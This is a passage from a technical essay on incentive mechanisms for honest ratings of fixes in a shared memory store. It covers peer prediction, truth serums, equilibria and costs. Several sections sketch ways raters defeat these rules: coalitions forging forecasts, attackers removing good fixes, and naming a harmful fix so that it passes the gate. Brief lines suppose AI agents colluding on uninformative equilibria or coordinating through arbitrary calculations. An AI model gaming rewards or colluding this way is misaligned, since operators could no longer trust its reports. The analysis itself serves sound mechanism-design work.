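Honesty is a rater's best choice only if the peer is likely to be honest. Suppose some raters approve everything and the rest are honest. A rater who saw a failure then expects a peer to report "worked" with a probability above the forecast's 40%. When more than a third of raters approve everything, that probability exceeds 60%, and the rater does better by approving too. If everyone approves everything, each rater earns 0.92, compared with 0.63 if everyone rates honestly.

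Honesty is more fragile when some raters reject everything. If they make up more than a quarter of all raters, a rater who saw the fix work does better by reporting "failed". In the earlier majority vote, it took about 38 adversaries out of 100 raters to outvote the honest raters of a sound fix. Under peer prediction, about 25 could be enough if the other raters know about them, because the reward would give those raters a reason to report "failed" too.

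The fourth assumption is that raters care only about the reward. Lehmann (2024) reviews more than 25 such rules in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* and points out that people who care what happens to their information behave very differently and need different rules. For a memory gate, an outside gain above 0.32, on the same scale as the payments, makes lying worthwhile, though the operator can raise that threshold by paying more.

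The calculations assume that twice the score is worth twice as much to the rater, which may be false even for a rater with no outside gain. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) shows that honesty may then stop being an equilibrium, for example when raters get a bonus for passing a threshold. Suppose the operator gives a badge to anyone who scores 0.92 on a rating. An honest rater gets it with probability 8/15, or 53%, while someone who approves the fix without trying it gets it with probability 67%.

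Miller and colleagues suggest using the score as the chance of winning a fixed prize. In the running example, the four payments could become chances of 100%, 0%, 47% and 80%, in the order of the first table. Raters who prefer a better chance of winning would then be honest, however much they value the prize. But the lottery adds randomness to the scores, so the operator needs more ratings to tell careful raters from careless ones.

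Peer prediction depends on raters believing that honesty earns them more points on average. An honest rater who saw the fix work loses 0.28 points one time in five, and may well blame honesty for the loss. Lehmann found that most of these rules are too complicated to explain to the people they are meant to motivate. Lehmann also considers the evidence that they work too weak to recommend them yet. Miller and colleagues propose that independent experts vouch for the system.

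### Paying more for a rare match

The system can bring the Brier payments closer to output agreement by adding or subtracting an amount that depends only on the peer's report. This doesn't change the rater's incentives, because the rater can't influence that report. If the system subtracts 0.28 whenever the peer reports "worked" and adds 0.28 whenever the peer reports "failed", the payments become 0.64 for a match on "worked", 0.96 for a match on "failed" and nothing for a mismatch. The margin for honesty is still 0.32. Peer prediction with two answers is therefore output agreement with a correctly chosen bonus for the rarer answer.

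*Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (Jurca and Faltings, 2009) gives the example of a plumber who is expected to satisfy three customers in four. A customer who matches another's complaint earns $2.62, and one who matches another's praise earns $1.54. With these payments, an honest report earns $1 more on average than a lie, whether or not the customer was satisfied. The system calculates the payments from the chance that a plumber is good and the chances that good and bad plumbers satisfy a customer.

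Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic (2017), in *Peer Truth Serum*, need only one of these facts, the overall frequency of each answer. In the simplest form of their rule, a rater who matches the peer on report *r* earns

$$\frac{1}{R(r)}$$

where *R*(*r*) is the share of raters whom the system expects to give that report. A mismatch earns nothing. In the running example a match on "worked" pays 1/(2/3) = 1.50 and a match on "failed" pays 1/(1/3) = 3.00. A rater who saw a failure expects 0.6 × 3.00 = 1.80 from honesty and 0.4 × 1.50 = 0.60 from lying. One who saw a success expects 1.20 from honesty and 0.60 from lying.

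A rater who hasn't tried the fix expects exactly 1.00 from either report, because the larger payment for the rarer answer offsets its smaller chance of a match. A rater who tests the fix and reports honestly earns 1.40 on average. The operator can therefore multiply the payments by 5 to cover $2 of effort. Nobody loses money under this scheme, and the average cost is $7 per rating, compared with $17 under the Brier rule.

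The conditions on raters are also weaker. Raters must start with the same odds, but they can differ in how strongly they react to what they see. With two possible answers, success and failure, it is enough that seeing either one makes a rater think it more likely than before. Output agreement also required that updated probability to be above one half.

The system still has to get *R* roughly right. The last column of the table gives the failure rates it can assume without creating an incentive to lie.

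| | Match on "worked" | Match on "failed" | Failure rates that keep raters honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example, 33% see a failure | 1.50 | 3.00 | 20% to 60% |
| Rare failures, 10% see a failure | 1.11 | 10.00 | 6.7% to 40% |

Faltings and colleagues proved that no payment rule based only on such reports can avoid this need across all possible starting beliefs. One rater might trust the store and see a fix fail, while another distrusts it and sees the fix work. Both could then estimate a 60% chance that a peer will report success. Under any such rule, they would expect the same reward as each other for a given report, so the rule can't make honesty strictly best for both.

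They propose taking *R* from a public tally of earlier reports. If the tally is wrong, raters may lie, but Faltings and colleagues proved that the lies push the tally back towards the truth, provided that the raters' own beliefs are more accurate than the tally. In the meantime, the lies can badly damage a memory gate. Suppose 10% of raters see failures, but the tally shows 5% because earlier raters hid theirs. A match on "failed" now pays 20, so even a rater who saw the fix work expects 1.33 from reporting "failed" and only 0.98 from reporting honestly. Everyone may then report "failed", whatever they saw, until the tally has risen enough, and a gate that acts on those reports would delete sound fixes.

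The operator could instead estimate the failure rate by testing randomly chosen fixes on machines like the raters'. If the true rate is 10%, about 400 test runs would give an estimate between 7% and 13%, which is inside the safe range, 95% of the time. Publishing the estimate would also help move the raters' own expectations closer to it.

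## Bayesian truth serum: asking raters to predict the other ratings

Peer prediction and the Peer Truth Serum both depend on the system's estimate of how often fixes fail. Dražen Prelec's *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004) shows how to do without that estimate. Each rater says whether the fix worked and predicts what percentage of the other raters will say it worked. The system rewards both answers and uses the predictions in place of the estimate.

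### The two parts of the score

The information score rewards a rater whose answer turns out to be more common than raters predicted. The prediction score rewards an accurate forecast. A rater who gives answer *k*, and forecasts a share $y_j$ for each possible answer *j*, earns

$$\ln\frac{\bar{x}_k}{\bar{y}_k} \;+\; \alpha \sum_j \bar{x}_j \ln\frac{y_j}{\bar{x}_j}$$

Here $\bar{x}_k$ is the share of raters who gave answer *k*, and $\bar{y}_k$ is the geometric mean of the raters' forecasts of that share (the *n*th root of the product of *n* forecasts). The operator chooses the weight α, which must be above zero. The second part is zero for a perfect forecast and negative for any other.

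Suppose 30 of 100 raters report "failed" and all 100 predicted that 20% would. "Failed" is 1.5 times as common as predicted, so each of the 30 earns an information score of ln 1.5, or about 0.41. The other 70 each get ln(0.7/0.8), or about −0.13, even though they are the majority. With α = 1, everyone also loses about 0.03 because their forecast was ten percentage points off. Payments always add up to zero at that weight, so raters earn nothing on average unless the operator adds a flat fee.

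### Why honesty pays

A rater who saw the fix fail takes this as evidence that failures are common. Raters who saw it work lack that evidence and forecast fewer failures. The first rater therefore expects the average forecast for "failed" to be too low, even if "worked" is still more likely to be the majority answer. Likewise, a rater who saw the fix work expects the others to underestimate how many raters will answer "worked".

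Bayes' rule makes this exact. In a large, honest crowd, the share of raters who report *k* is simply the chance that this fix produces result *k*, which depends on its state, sound or broken. Take another rater, who saw *t* and forecasts Pr(*k* | *t*). If raters' results are independent once the state is fixed, then

$$\ln\frac{\Pr(k \mid \text{state})}{\Pr(k \mid t)} = \ln \Pr(\text{state} \mid t, k) - \ln \Pr(\text{state} \mid t)$$

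The information score is the average of this quantity over all the other raters. The last term doesn't depend on *k*. The term before it is the logarithmic scoring rule, applied to a forecast of the fix's true state that combines the other rater's signal with the reported one, so raters are scored as though the operator could check whether the fix was sound. Because the rule is proper, a rater does best by reporting the signal they actually saw.

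The table gives the information scores in the running example, where a sound fix works for 80% of people and a broken one works for nobody.

| | Fix is sound | Fix is broken | Average, rater saw "worked" | Average, rater saw "failed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater reports "worked" | 0.14 | −3.69 | 0.14 | −1.78 |
| Rater reports "failed" | −0.22 | 0.51 | −0.22 | 0.15 |

The −3.69 is for a rater who falsely approves when none of the other 99 raters do and everyone forecast that 40% would approve. The method also rewards honesty when failures are rare, which output agreement failed to do. If 90% of raters see "worked", one who saw a failure gains about 0.3 on average by reporting it and loses about 1.4 by hiding it. The operator doesn't need to know the failure rate, but the raters still need a common prior.

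Careless raters also score badly. With α = 1, a rater who approves the fix without testing it and forecasts the starting odds loses about 0.7 points on average, while honest testers break even. Almost all of that loss comes from the one fix in six that is broken, where the careless rater loses nearly 5 points. An operator who can't collect fines therefore gives up most of the deterrent.

### Three raters instead of a hundred

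The argument treats the share of "worked" reports as the fix's true success rate, which is reasonable only for a large crowd. How large depends on the raters' prior, which the operator doesn't know. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses the score to train language models with a crowd of 64 responses, but a new memory entry may have only three ratings.

*A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2012) shows that the original score can reward false reports when there are only three raters. In its example, translated to stored fixes, 70% of fixes work for 80% of people and the rest work for 10%. A rater who sees a success scores -0.450 on average for reporting it and 0.298 for reporting a failure. This happens because Prelec's formula for finite groups smooths the shares so that none is zero. With three raters, a single "worked" from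 another rater counts as a share of two thirds. Raters who saw a success forecast a share of 76%, so "worked" falls short of the forecast even when everyone saw the fix work.

Their robust version takes the same two answers from each rater but scores them differently:

1. The system picks two other raters of the same fix, a reference and a peer.
2. It takes the reference's forecast of "worked" and moves it up if the rater reported "worked", or down if the rater reported "failed". The size of the move is the distance from the forecast to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer.
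3. It scores the moved forecast *y* against the peer's report, paying 2*y* − *y*² if the peer reported "worked" and 1 − *y*² if not. It scores the rater's own forecast by the same formula and adds the two.

Suppose the reference saw the fix fail and forecasts a 40% chance of a "worked" rating. If the rater reports "worked", the forecast moves to 80%, and if the rater reports "failed", it moves to 0%. A rater who also saw a failure, and knew that the reference had seen one, would put the peer's chance of success at 13%. The formula is a rescaled Brier rule, so the forecast closer to the rater's belief earns more on average. Here that is 0%, so "failed" is the better report. Averaged over what the reference may have seen, a rater who saw a failure earns 0.84 from this part by being honest and 0.58 by lying. After a success, the figures are 0.81 and 0.68.

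Witkowski and Parkes proved that honesty is a strict equilibrium for any group of three or more, whatever the common prior, provided that no kind of fix always works or always fails. (The running example breaks that condition, but honesty still earns the most there.) Payments stay between 0 and 2, so nobody owes money, whereas a forecast of 0% or 100% can cost an unlimited amount under the original score. The robust version handles only two possible answers, but Radanovic and Faltings (2013) extended it to more in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Non-Binary Signals*.

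### Overruling the majority

Honest reports can still lead to a bad decision, because the majority can be wrong. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) uses the forecasts to correct for this. It picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people give than the average forecast predicted.

Their example is the question "Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania?" Most people say yes, because it is a large and famous city, and expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg say no and expect to be outvoted. The average forecast for "yes" is therefore very high. The actual share of "yes" answers is lower than this forecast, so the method selects "no".

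A memory store could have the same problem. Suppose half of its fixes are good and work for 90% of people, and the other half are flawed and work for 60%. A majority vote would keep them all, because even the flawed fixes work for most people. A rater who saw a fix succeed would predict that 78% of other raters will approve of it, and one who saw it fail would predict 66%.

| | Actual approval | Average forecast | Surprisingly popular answer |
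|---|---|---|---|
| Good fix | 90% | 77% | "worked" |
| Flawed fix | 60% | 73% | "failed" |

The rule is useful when nobody knows the two success rates, or when they differ between kinds of entry. An operator who knew them could require 75% approval instead.

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, and it made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The art questions most resemble a memory store in which failures are rare, because everyone knew that expensive works are rare and leaned towards a low price. The average professional had a 30% chance of putting a $100,000 work in the right price range, but the panel's majority vote put such a work above $30,000 only 10% of the time. The rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

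The rule has no such advantage when raters err at random instead of leaning the same way. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied language models answering multiple-choice questions with the options shuffled, which removes any general lean towards one option. They proved that the right answer's expected lead is then at least as large under a majority vote as under the rule. Ratings of stored fixes lean towards "worked", so the rule can help more there.

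### Lying in the forecast

Raters can lie in their forecasts as well as in their ratings. In the example where 30 of 100 raters report "failed", suppose 20 of those 30 forecast 1% instead of 20%. The geometric mean falls to 0.2^0.8 × 0.01^0.2, or about 11%, and the information score for "failed" rises from 0.41 to 1.00, although nobody's experience of the fix has changed. Very low forecasts reduce a geometric mean more than an ordinary average, which would still be 16% here.

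The liars lose points for this in their prediction score. Forecasting 1% when 30% report "failed" loses 0.78 points, compared with 0.03 for forecasting 20%. The table gives total scores with α = 1.

| | Everyone forecasts 20% | Twenty raters forecast 1% |
|---|---|---|
| The twenty, who report "failed" | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| Ten others who report "failed" | 0.38 | 0.98 |
| Seventy who report "worked" | −0.16 | −0.20 |

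The scheme leaves each of the twenty 0.15 worse off and mostly benefits ten bystanders. A rater who tried it alone would gain 0.03 and lose 0.75. But if the twenty know that 30% will report "failed" and all tell a milder lie by forecasting 12.5%, each ends up about 0.02 better off than with a forecast of 20%. If the operator sets α below about 0.8, even the 1% forecast benefits the group. An operator who cares mainly about the ratings might well set α low, which would reduce the penalty for lying.

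Attackers who want a particular decision have more to gain. In the store where good fixes work for 90% of people, suppose some of the 100 raters want a good fix removed, and the honest raters don't know about them. The attackers report "failed" and forecast 99% approval. On average, 12 attackers are enough to make "failed" surprisingly popular. They would need 17 if they copied the forecasts of honest raters who saw a failure, and 45 to win a majority vote. The rule catches flawed fixes that a majority vote would always keep, but attackers can also use it to remove good fixes much more easily.

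Prelec and colleagues anticipated dishonest forecasts and suggest discouraging them by paying raters according to their truth serum scores. In this attack, the penalty would be too small to stop someone who badly wants the fix removed. Each attacker loses about 0.45 points for a 99% forecast under the original score with α = 1, but only about 0.04 under the robust version, because its formula protects all raters from large losses, including dishonest ones.

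*Mechanisms for Making Accurate Decisions in Biased Crowds* (Riley, 2015) considers raters who all want the decision to match their own opinion. Each forecasts 0% support for their own answer so that its actual support looks surprisingly high. These forecasts cancel out, so the surprisingly popular rule gives the same result as a majority vote. Riley also proved that if a rule involves no randomness, treats both answers and all raters alike, and gives such raters no reason to lie, it must agree with the majority unless someone forecasts exactly 0% or 100%. Choosing the answer whose supporters have the highest average truth-serum score would be even worse, because a single saboteur could vote for an answer and give a forecast so inaccurate that the penalty greatly lowers that answer's average.

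Riley's partial remedy is to use the median forecast, which a few extreme values barely change. In simulations where half the raters were honest and half strategic, a rule combining the vote with the median forecast made 25–50% fewer mistakes than a majority vote. But Riley's strategic raters push the result in both directions, while attackers on a memory entry all push it the same way. In the example, comparing approval with the median forecast raises the number of attackers needed only from 12 to 14, because their false votes still count.

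*Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (Schoenebeck and Tao, 2021) protects much better against attackers by having honest raters include the attackers' votes in their forecasts. Raters with a fixed preference can declare it, and the system then enters the vote and forecast that most help their side, so they gain nothing by pretending to be neutral. In a large crowd, no coalition of less than half the raters can then change the outcome to its advantage. But Schoenebeck and Tao proved that this guarantee fails unless everyone knows how many raters are committed to each side. Users of an open memory store cannot know how many of the other accounts belong to attackers.

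### The cost of a second question

Forecasting other people's ratings takes more thought than rating a fix, which takes one click. Hosseini, Mandal and colleagues measured the difference in *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!*, where 720 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, compared countries by population, films by earnings and paintings by price. The workers took longer as the forecasting question became more detailed, though they rated the formats as about equally difficult.

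Asking raters only which answer would be most common reduced errors in picking the top item for countries and films, but not for paintings. A memory product could collect this forecast with a second click by asking "Would most people say this worked?" That would help the aggregation rule but not the truth serum, which needs percentages. Hosseini and colleagues also needed some questions with known answers to work out how to convert such replies into numbers.

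Raters who find forecasting too hard will probably guess or say 50%. According to Prelec and colleagues, this only moves the surprisingly popular answer closer to the majority's. That may have happened in their general-knowledge study, the only one they ran on Mechanical Turk. The average forecast there was between 40% and 60% for 81% of the questions, compared with 22% in the other studies. Choosing the surprisingly popular answer cut errors by 14%, compared with 48% for state capitals. Uninformative forecasts do more harm to the truth serum. If everyone forecasts 50%, the information score rewards whichever answer is most common, so raters have the same reason to hide a rare failure as they do under output agreement.

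The operator could ask only some raters for forecasts. In the robust version, one person's forecast can serve as the reference for many others, although that person then influences many rewards. AI agents can add a percentage to a report with almost no extra computation, so the extra work falls mainly on human users.

Asking raters for more information can also give a stronger guarantee. Witkowski and Parkes designed another rule in which each rater makes one forecast before trying the fix and another afterwards. The rule needs only two raters and no common prior. It suits stored fixes better than opinion polls, because a rater retrieves a fix before finding out whether it works, whereas people usually already have an opinion when they are polled.

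Other methods do not ask raters for forecasts. Radanovic and Faltings (2018), in *Partial Truthfulness in Minimal Peer Prediction Mechanisms with Limited Knowledge*, describe a rule that pays each new group of raters by the Peer Truth Serum formula, using a different guess at how common each answer is. The rule learns to favour the guesses that produce the most disagreement, which is a sign of honesty because a badly wrong guess pushes everyone towards the same report. The expected number of dishonest reports grows only with the logarithm of the number of raters, but the proof assumes that no rater is an adversary. Ai and colleagues instead use past answers to calculate how often one model gives a particular answer when another model gives the same answer or a different one. These frequencies replace the forecasts, but the method works only if the same raters have answered many of the same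 questions.

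## Why honest rating is only one of several equilibria, and scoring across many entries

Output agreement, peer prediction and the truth serums also have equilibria in which no report depends on whether the fix worked, and raters often receive higher rewards in these than in the honest equilibrium.

### Approving everything pays more

Under peer prediction with the Brier rule, raters in the running example earn 0.92 each if everyone always reports "worked", but 0.63 if everyone is honest. A rater who reported "failed" when everyone else reported "worked" would earn only 0.28, so nobody gains by switching. If everyone always reports "failed", each earns 0.68, and a rater who switched to "worked" would earn −0.28. Raters therefore earn more when they all give the same fixed answer than when they are all honest, and they each save ten minutes of testing.

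These equilibria are uninformative. In another of this kind, each rater ignores the fix and reports "worked" at random 60% of the time, which gives both answers the same expected score of 0.44. Other equilibria are partly informative. For example, if raters who see a failure report "worked" one time in three, no rater gains by doing otherwise, and everyone's expected score is 0.65, slightly higher than under honest rating.

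The table gives average rewards for four of the rules in the running example. In the last row, raters who all give one answer also forecast that everyone will give it.

| | All honest | All report "worked" | All report "failed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output agreement | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Peer prediction, Brier rule | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Peer Truth Serum, fixed estimate | 1.40 | 1.50 | 3.00 |
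| Robust Bayesian truth serum | 1.63 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Prelec's original truth serum does better. When all raters give the same answer and predict that everyone else will too, their information score is ln(1/1) = 0, while honest raters average about 0.14. But the prediction score subtracts a share α of that average, leaving honest raters with (1 − α) × 0.14. For honesty to score higher than blind agreement, the operator must set α below 1, which weakens the penalty for dishonest forecasts.

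Experimental results differ on how often people settle on uninformative equilibria. AI agents trained to maximise their reward could find these equilibria by trial and error, without communicating.

### Why these equilibria are so hard to remove

Waggoner and Chen proved that every rule of this kind has at least one uninformative equilibrium. If all the other raters ignore the fix, a rater's own test result doesn't help predict what a peer will report, so the rater has no reason to use it. The raters are then playing an ordinary game with a few possible reports, and John Nash proved that every such game has an equilibrium if players may choose at random.

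Jurca and Faltings showed in 2005 that with two raters, one entry and two answers, an uninformative equilibrium always pays more than honesty. In the running example, honesty is a strict equilibrium only if a rater earns more by matching the peer than by not matching, whichever answer the peer gives. Honest raters sometimes fail to match, so on average they earn less than the larger of the two payments for a match. If both raters always give the answer with that larger payment, they receive it every time.

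The system can avoid this result by using more reports. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, assume that the system knows the prior and that there are two possible answers. They first choose a scoring rule under which honesty pays more than any partly informative equilibrium, such as one where raters hide one failure in three. They then use all the other raters' reports to adjust each rater's payment, so that honesty also pays more than constant answers. For example, a system could fine a rater whenever all the others agree. In the running example, this would also fine honest raters, because a broken fix fails for everyone and so their reports all agree.

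Ratings of other entries are more useful. If raters call every fix in the store a failure, their agreement on any one fix is no evidence that they tested it.

### Subtracting the agreement that would happen anyway

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, turned this into a payment rule for jobs such as peer grading, where people may give a grade without reading the work. For memory entries, the rule works as follows:

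1. Two raters report on the same fix. The system counts 1 if their reports match and 0 if not.
2. The system takes one more report from each of them, on two different fixes, and again counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.
3. Each rater earns the first number minus the second.

| What both raters do | Match on the same fix | Match on different fixes | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | 0.733 | 0.556 | 0.178 |
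| Always report "worked" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Report "worked" at random, 2/3 of the time | 0.556 | 0.556 | 0 |
| Report the opposite of what they saw | 0.733 | 0.556 | 0.178 |

On different fixes, honest raters match only by luck, with probability (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 5/9, or 0.556.

The system uses each report once in step 1 and once in step 2, so a rater who reports "failed" gains when a peer says the same about this fix and loses when a peer says it about another one. A rater who saw a failure expects 0.6 − 0.333 = 0.267 from reporting it and 0.4 − 0.667 = −0.267 from hiding it. When failures are rare, the rater expects 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 from reporting it and 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3 from hiding it. Honest reporting has the higher expected score in both cases, even though the operator has estimated nothing. With more ratings per person, the system can replace the single comparison in step 2 with approval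 rates. If one rater approved 8 of 10 other fixes and the peer approved 6 of 10, the system subtracts 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56.

Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that no equilibrium gives any rater a higher reward than the one in which everyone tests the entries and reports honestly. The result holds even if raters differ in accuracy, as long as each does better than chance and all entries look alike before testing. The equilibrium in which everyone reports the opposite of what they found gives the same reward, but they consider it unnatural and risky. The operator can't rule it out from the reports alone. Liu, Wang and Chen (2020), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, assume that the operator knows one extra fact, such as whether more than half of the entries are good.

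The rule can be expensive. For an honest rating to earn enough to cover $2 of effort, the operator must multiply payments by about 11 in the running example. When failures are rare, honest raters earn only 0.06 per rating before multiplying, so the multiplier rises to about 33. To avoid fining anyone, Dasgupta and Ghosh suggest adding 1 to every payment before multiplying. The average cost is then about $13 or $35 per rating, and a rater who approves everything blindly still earns all but $2 of that. In the running example, the Peer Truth Serum cost $7, but its operator had to know roughly how often fixes fail.

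Blind approval also remains an equilibrium, though a poorly paid one. Dasgupta and Ghosh propose mixing in a few trusted raters who always test, and the system doesn't need to know who they are. If everyone else approves blindly, a rater who starts testing earns something whenever their peer is a trusted rater, while blind approval still earns zero. The proof works for any share of trusted raters, but the operator has to scale up the payments. If 1% of raters are trusted, the first person to start testing earns 0.0018 on average. To raise that to $2, the operator must multiply payments by about 1,100, and then pays about $200 per rating once everyone is honest.

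Making honesty the highest-paying equilibrium may still help raters reach it. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites simulations in which raters gradually move towards strategies that earn more. In those simulations, honest rating was much more stable with rules under which it paid the most.

### More than two answers

Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule can fail when raters choose from more than two answers. Suppose they can report "worked", "warnings" (the fix worked, but with warnings) or "failed", and see these results 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. For each pair of results, the table shows how much more often two raters see that pair on the same fix than on different fixes. The numbers are invented for illustration.

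| | Peer saw "worked" | Peer saw "warnings" | Peer saw "failed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater saw "worked" | +0.03 | +0.02 | −0.05 |
| Rater saw "warnings" | +0.02 | +0.01 | −0.03 |
| Rater saw "failed" | −0.05 | −0.03 | +0.08 |

Under the original rule, honest raters earn the sum of the diagonal, 0.12. If they all report warnings as "worked", they also match in the two cells marked +0.02 and earn 0.16, but the warnings never reach the gate.

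Shnayder and colleagues' correlated agreement removes this gain by counting every pair with a positive number as a match. Honest raters earn 0.16, the sum of all the positive numbers, which is the most any strategies can earn. Each row adds up to zero, so a rater who always gives the same answer earns nothing, whatever the peer does. Shnayder and colleagues call these two properties together informed truthfulness.

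This guarantee is slightly weaker than the one for two answers. Raters who merge "warnings" into "worked" still earn 0.16, the same as honest raters, because the first two rows have the same pattern of plus and minus signs. Honesty is strictly best if no two rows and no two columns share a pattern, as Zheng, Yu and Chen (2021) explain in *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction*. Star ratings can meet this condition, because three stars may be positively correlated with two, three and four, and four stars with three, four and five.

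Shnayder and colleagues checked how often these conditions hold in 325,523 peer grades from 17 online courses. The original rule requires that one rater's grade make every different grade from another rater less likely. This held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none with four or five. Under correlated agreement, merging grades would have lowered raters' payments on roughly half of the 104 questions.

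If the operator knows the signs in the table, two raters and three entries are enough. Otherwise, the system can estimate the signs from reports on half of the entries and use them to score the other half, and vice versa. The number of entries needed for this grows with the cube of the number of possible answers, so a five-star scale needs about 16 times as many entries as a choice between "worked" and "failed".

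### Paying for shared information

Kong and Schoenebeck proposed a more general principle, which *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021) summarises. The system pays each rater the mutual information between their reports and a peer's, a measure of how much one set of reports reveals about the other:

$$I = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\ln\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

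Here *p*(*x*, *y*) is how often the rater reports *x* and the peer reports *y* on the same fix, and *p*(*x*) and *p*(*y*) are how often each gives those answers overall. In the running example, honest raters share 0.079 units. A rater who hides half of all failures shares 0.030, and one who approves everything shares none.

Raters can't increase this number by distorting what they saw, because distortion adds no information about the peer. This is the data processing inequality. It makes honesty a best choice whatever strategy the peer uses, so the rule is called dominantly truthful. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, by contrast, an honest rater whose peer reports the opposite of the truth loses 0.178.

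The formula uses long-run frequencies, but no calculation on a fixed number of entries gives the right mutual information on average (Kong 2026, *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality*).

Kong had solved this earlier, in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (2019), by measuring information differently. When there are two possible answers, both raters test the same four fixes, and the system splits the fixes into two pairs. A pair scores 1 if the raters agree that one fix worked and the other failed. It scores −1 if each rater approves only the fix the other rejects. Any other result scores 0. The payment is the product of the two scores.

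Each score is the determinant of a small table that counts how often the raters gave each combination of answers. The average payment is therefore proportional to

$$\left(p_{ww}\,p_{ff} - p_{wf}\,p_{fw}\right)^2$$

where $p_{wf}$, for example, is the chance that the rater reports "worked" and the peer reports "failed". A rater who distorts their reports multiplies the bracket by a number between −1 and 1, so the square can't increase. Hiding half of all failures halves the bracket and cuts the reward to a quarter. A peer's lies shrink the bracket too, but don't change the rater's best choice.

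The payments are very erratic with only four fixes. Honest raters in the running example average 0.032 and get zero about 94% of the time. To pay them an average of $8 for four tests, the operator would have to multiply payments by about 250, and an unlucky honest rater would then owe about $250. Using more fixes makes the payments steadier.

Kong (2026) proved that a rule needs at least four entries when there are two possible answers, and 2*n* entries when there are *n*. The bound applies to any rule that pays nothing for unrelated reports and never rewards raters for distorting what they saw, however their observations are related. Dasgupta and Ghosh need only three entries because they assume that raters' observations are positively related. Kong also found that no such rule works for both raters if their scales differ in size. If a person gives one to five stars and an AI agent reports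 only pass or fail, the person's average payment must be zero. The operator would have to convert the stars to pass or fail before scoring them, and could not then reward the extra detail.

| Rule | Entries needed | What the operator must know | Honesty compared with other strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dasgupta and Ghosh, two answers | 3 | That raters' results are positively related | Pays the most if all are honest; ties with reversed reports |
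| Correlated agreement | 3, or many if the signs are unknown | Which answers go together | Pays the most if all are honest; may tie with merged answers |
| Determinant rule | 4 for two answers, 2*n* for *n* | Nothing | Best whatever the peer's strategy |
| Mutual information | No fixed number is enough | Nothing | Best whatever the peer's strategy |

Users of a memory store may try only one or two fixes each, which is too few for the determinant rule. *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (Liu and Chen, 2018) describes a method that, with enough raters, needs each to rate only about two entries. The system gives each entry to three raters and uses all the reports to estimate how often raters mistake good entries for bad ones or bad ones for good. It then corrects the payments for these errors, so that a report earns on average what it would if the operator knew the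 truth. The operator must still know which answer, good or bad, is right more often.

### Rating by the first letter

All these rules assume that raters can't tell entries apart before testing them, but stored fixes have names. Suppose raters approve every fix whose name begins with A to M and reject the rest, and half the names fall in each group. Two such raters always agree on the same fix and agree half the time on different fixes. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule they earn 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, nearly three times the honest reward, without testing anything.

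| | All honest | All rate by first letter |
|---|---|---|
| Dasgupta and Ghosh | 0.178 | 0.5 |
| Mutual information | 0.079 | 0.69 |
| Determinant rule, four fixes | 0.032 | 0.25 |

Rating by first letter is an equilibrium too, because a lone honest rater's results are unrelated to the first letter and earn zero. A few trusted raters can disrupt blind approval, but not this convention. If all dishonest peers rate by first letter, honesty is always a rater's best choice under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule only when more than 79% of possible peers are honest. Under the convention, the gate keeps half of the store and deletes the rest, regardless of quality. Anyone who knows the convention can protect a harmful fix by giving it a name that starts with an approved letter.

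Liu and colleagues point out that no mechanism without access to the truth can guarantee honest reports if raters can coordinate on side information. The system receives only reports, and reports based on the alphabet may look exactly like accurate reports on a store where every fix works for everyone or for no one.

Raters can exploit visible features of entries without coordinating. Suppose half of the entries are shell commands that work 90% of the time, as in the rare-failures example. The other half are workarounds for an outside service, of which half are broken and the rest work for 80% of people. A rater who approves all commands and rejects all workarounds, without testing either, scores 0.25 against honest peers. A rater who tests everything scores 0.32. The system can correct this by comparing commands only with other commands and workarounds only with other workarounds, which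 reduces the score for untested reports to zero. But the operator has to notice every such feature before the raters do.

Hiding names and shuffling the order removes the easiest features for raters to coordinate on. But raters still have to see the fix to try it, and they could coordinate on other features of its text, such as its length or whether it contains a digit. Two AI agents could even agree to base their ratings on an arbitrary calculation from the characters. The system could paraphrase an explanation differently for each rater, but it can't paraphrase a command that has to run exactly as written.

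### Raters with different needs

Random pairing can also leave honest testing unrewarded when the same fix works for some users and not for others. Suppose half of the raters use Linux and half use Windows, while half of the fixes work only on Linux and half only on Windows. Two honest Linux users agree on every fix and each earn 0.5 under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule. An honest Linux user and an honest Windows user always disagree on the same fix and agree half the time on different ones, so each earns −0.5. With random peers, honest testing therefore earns zero on average.

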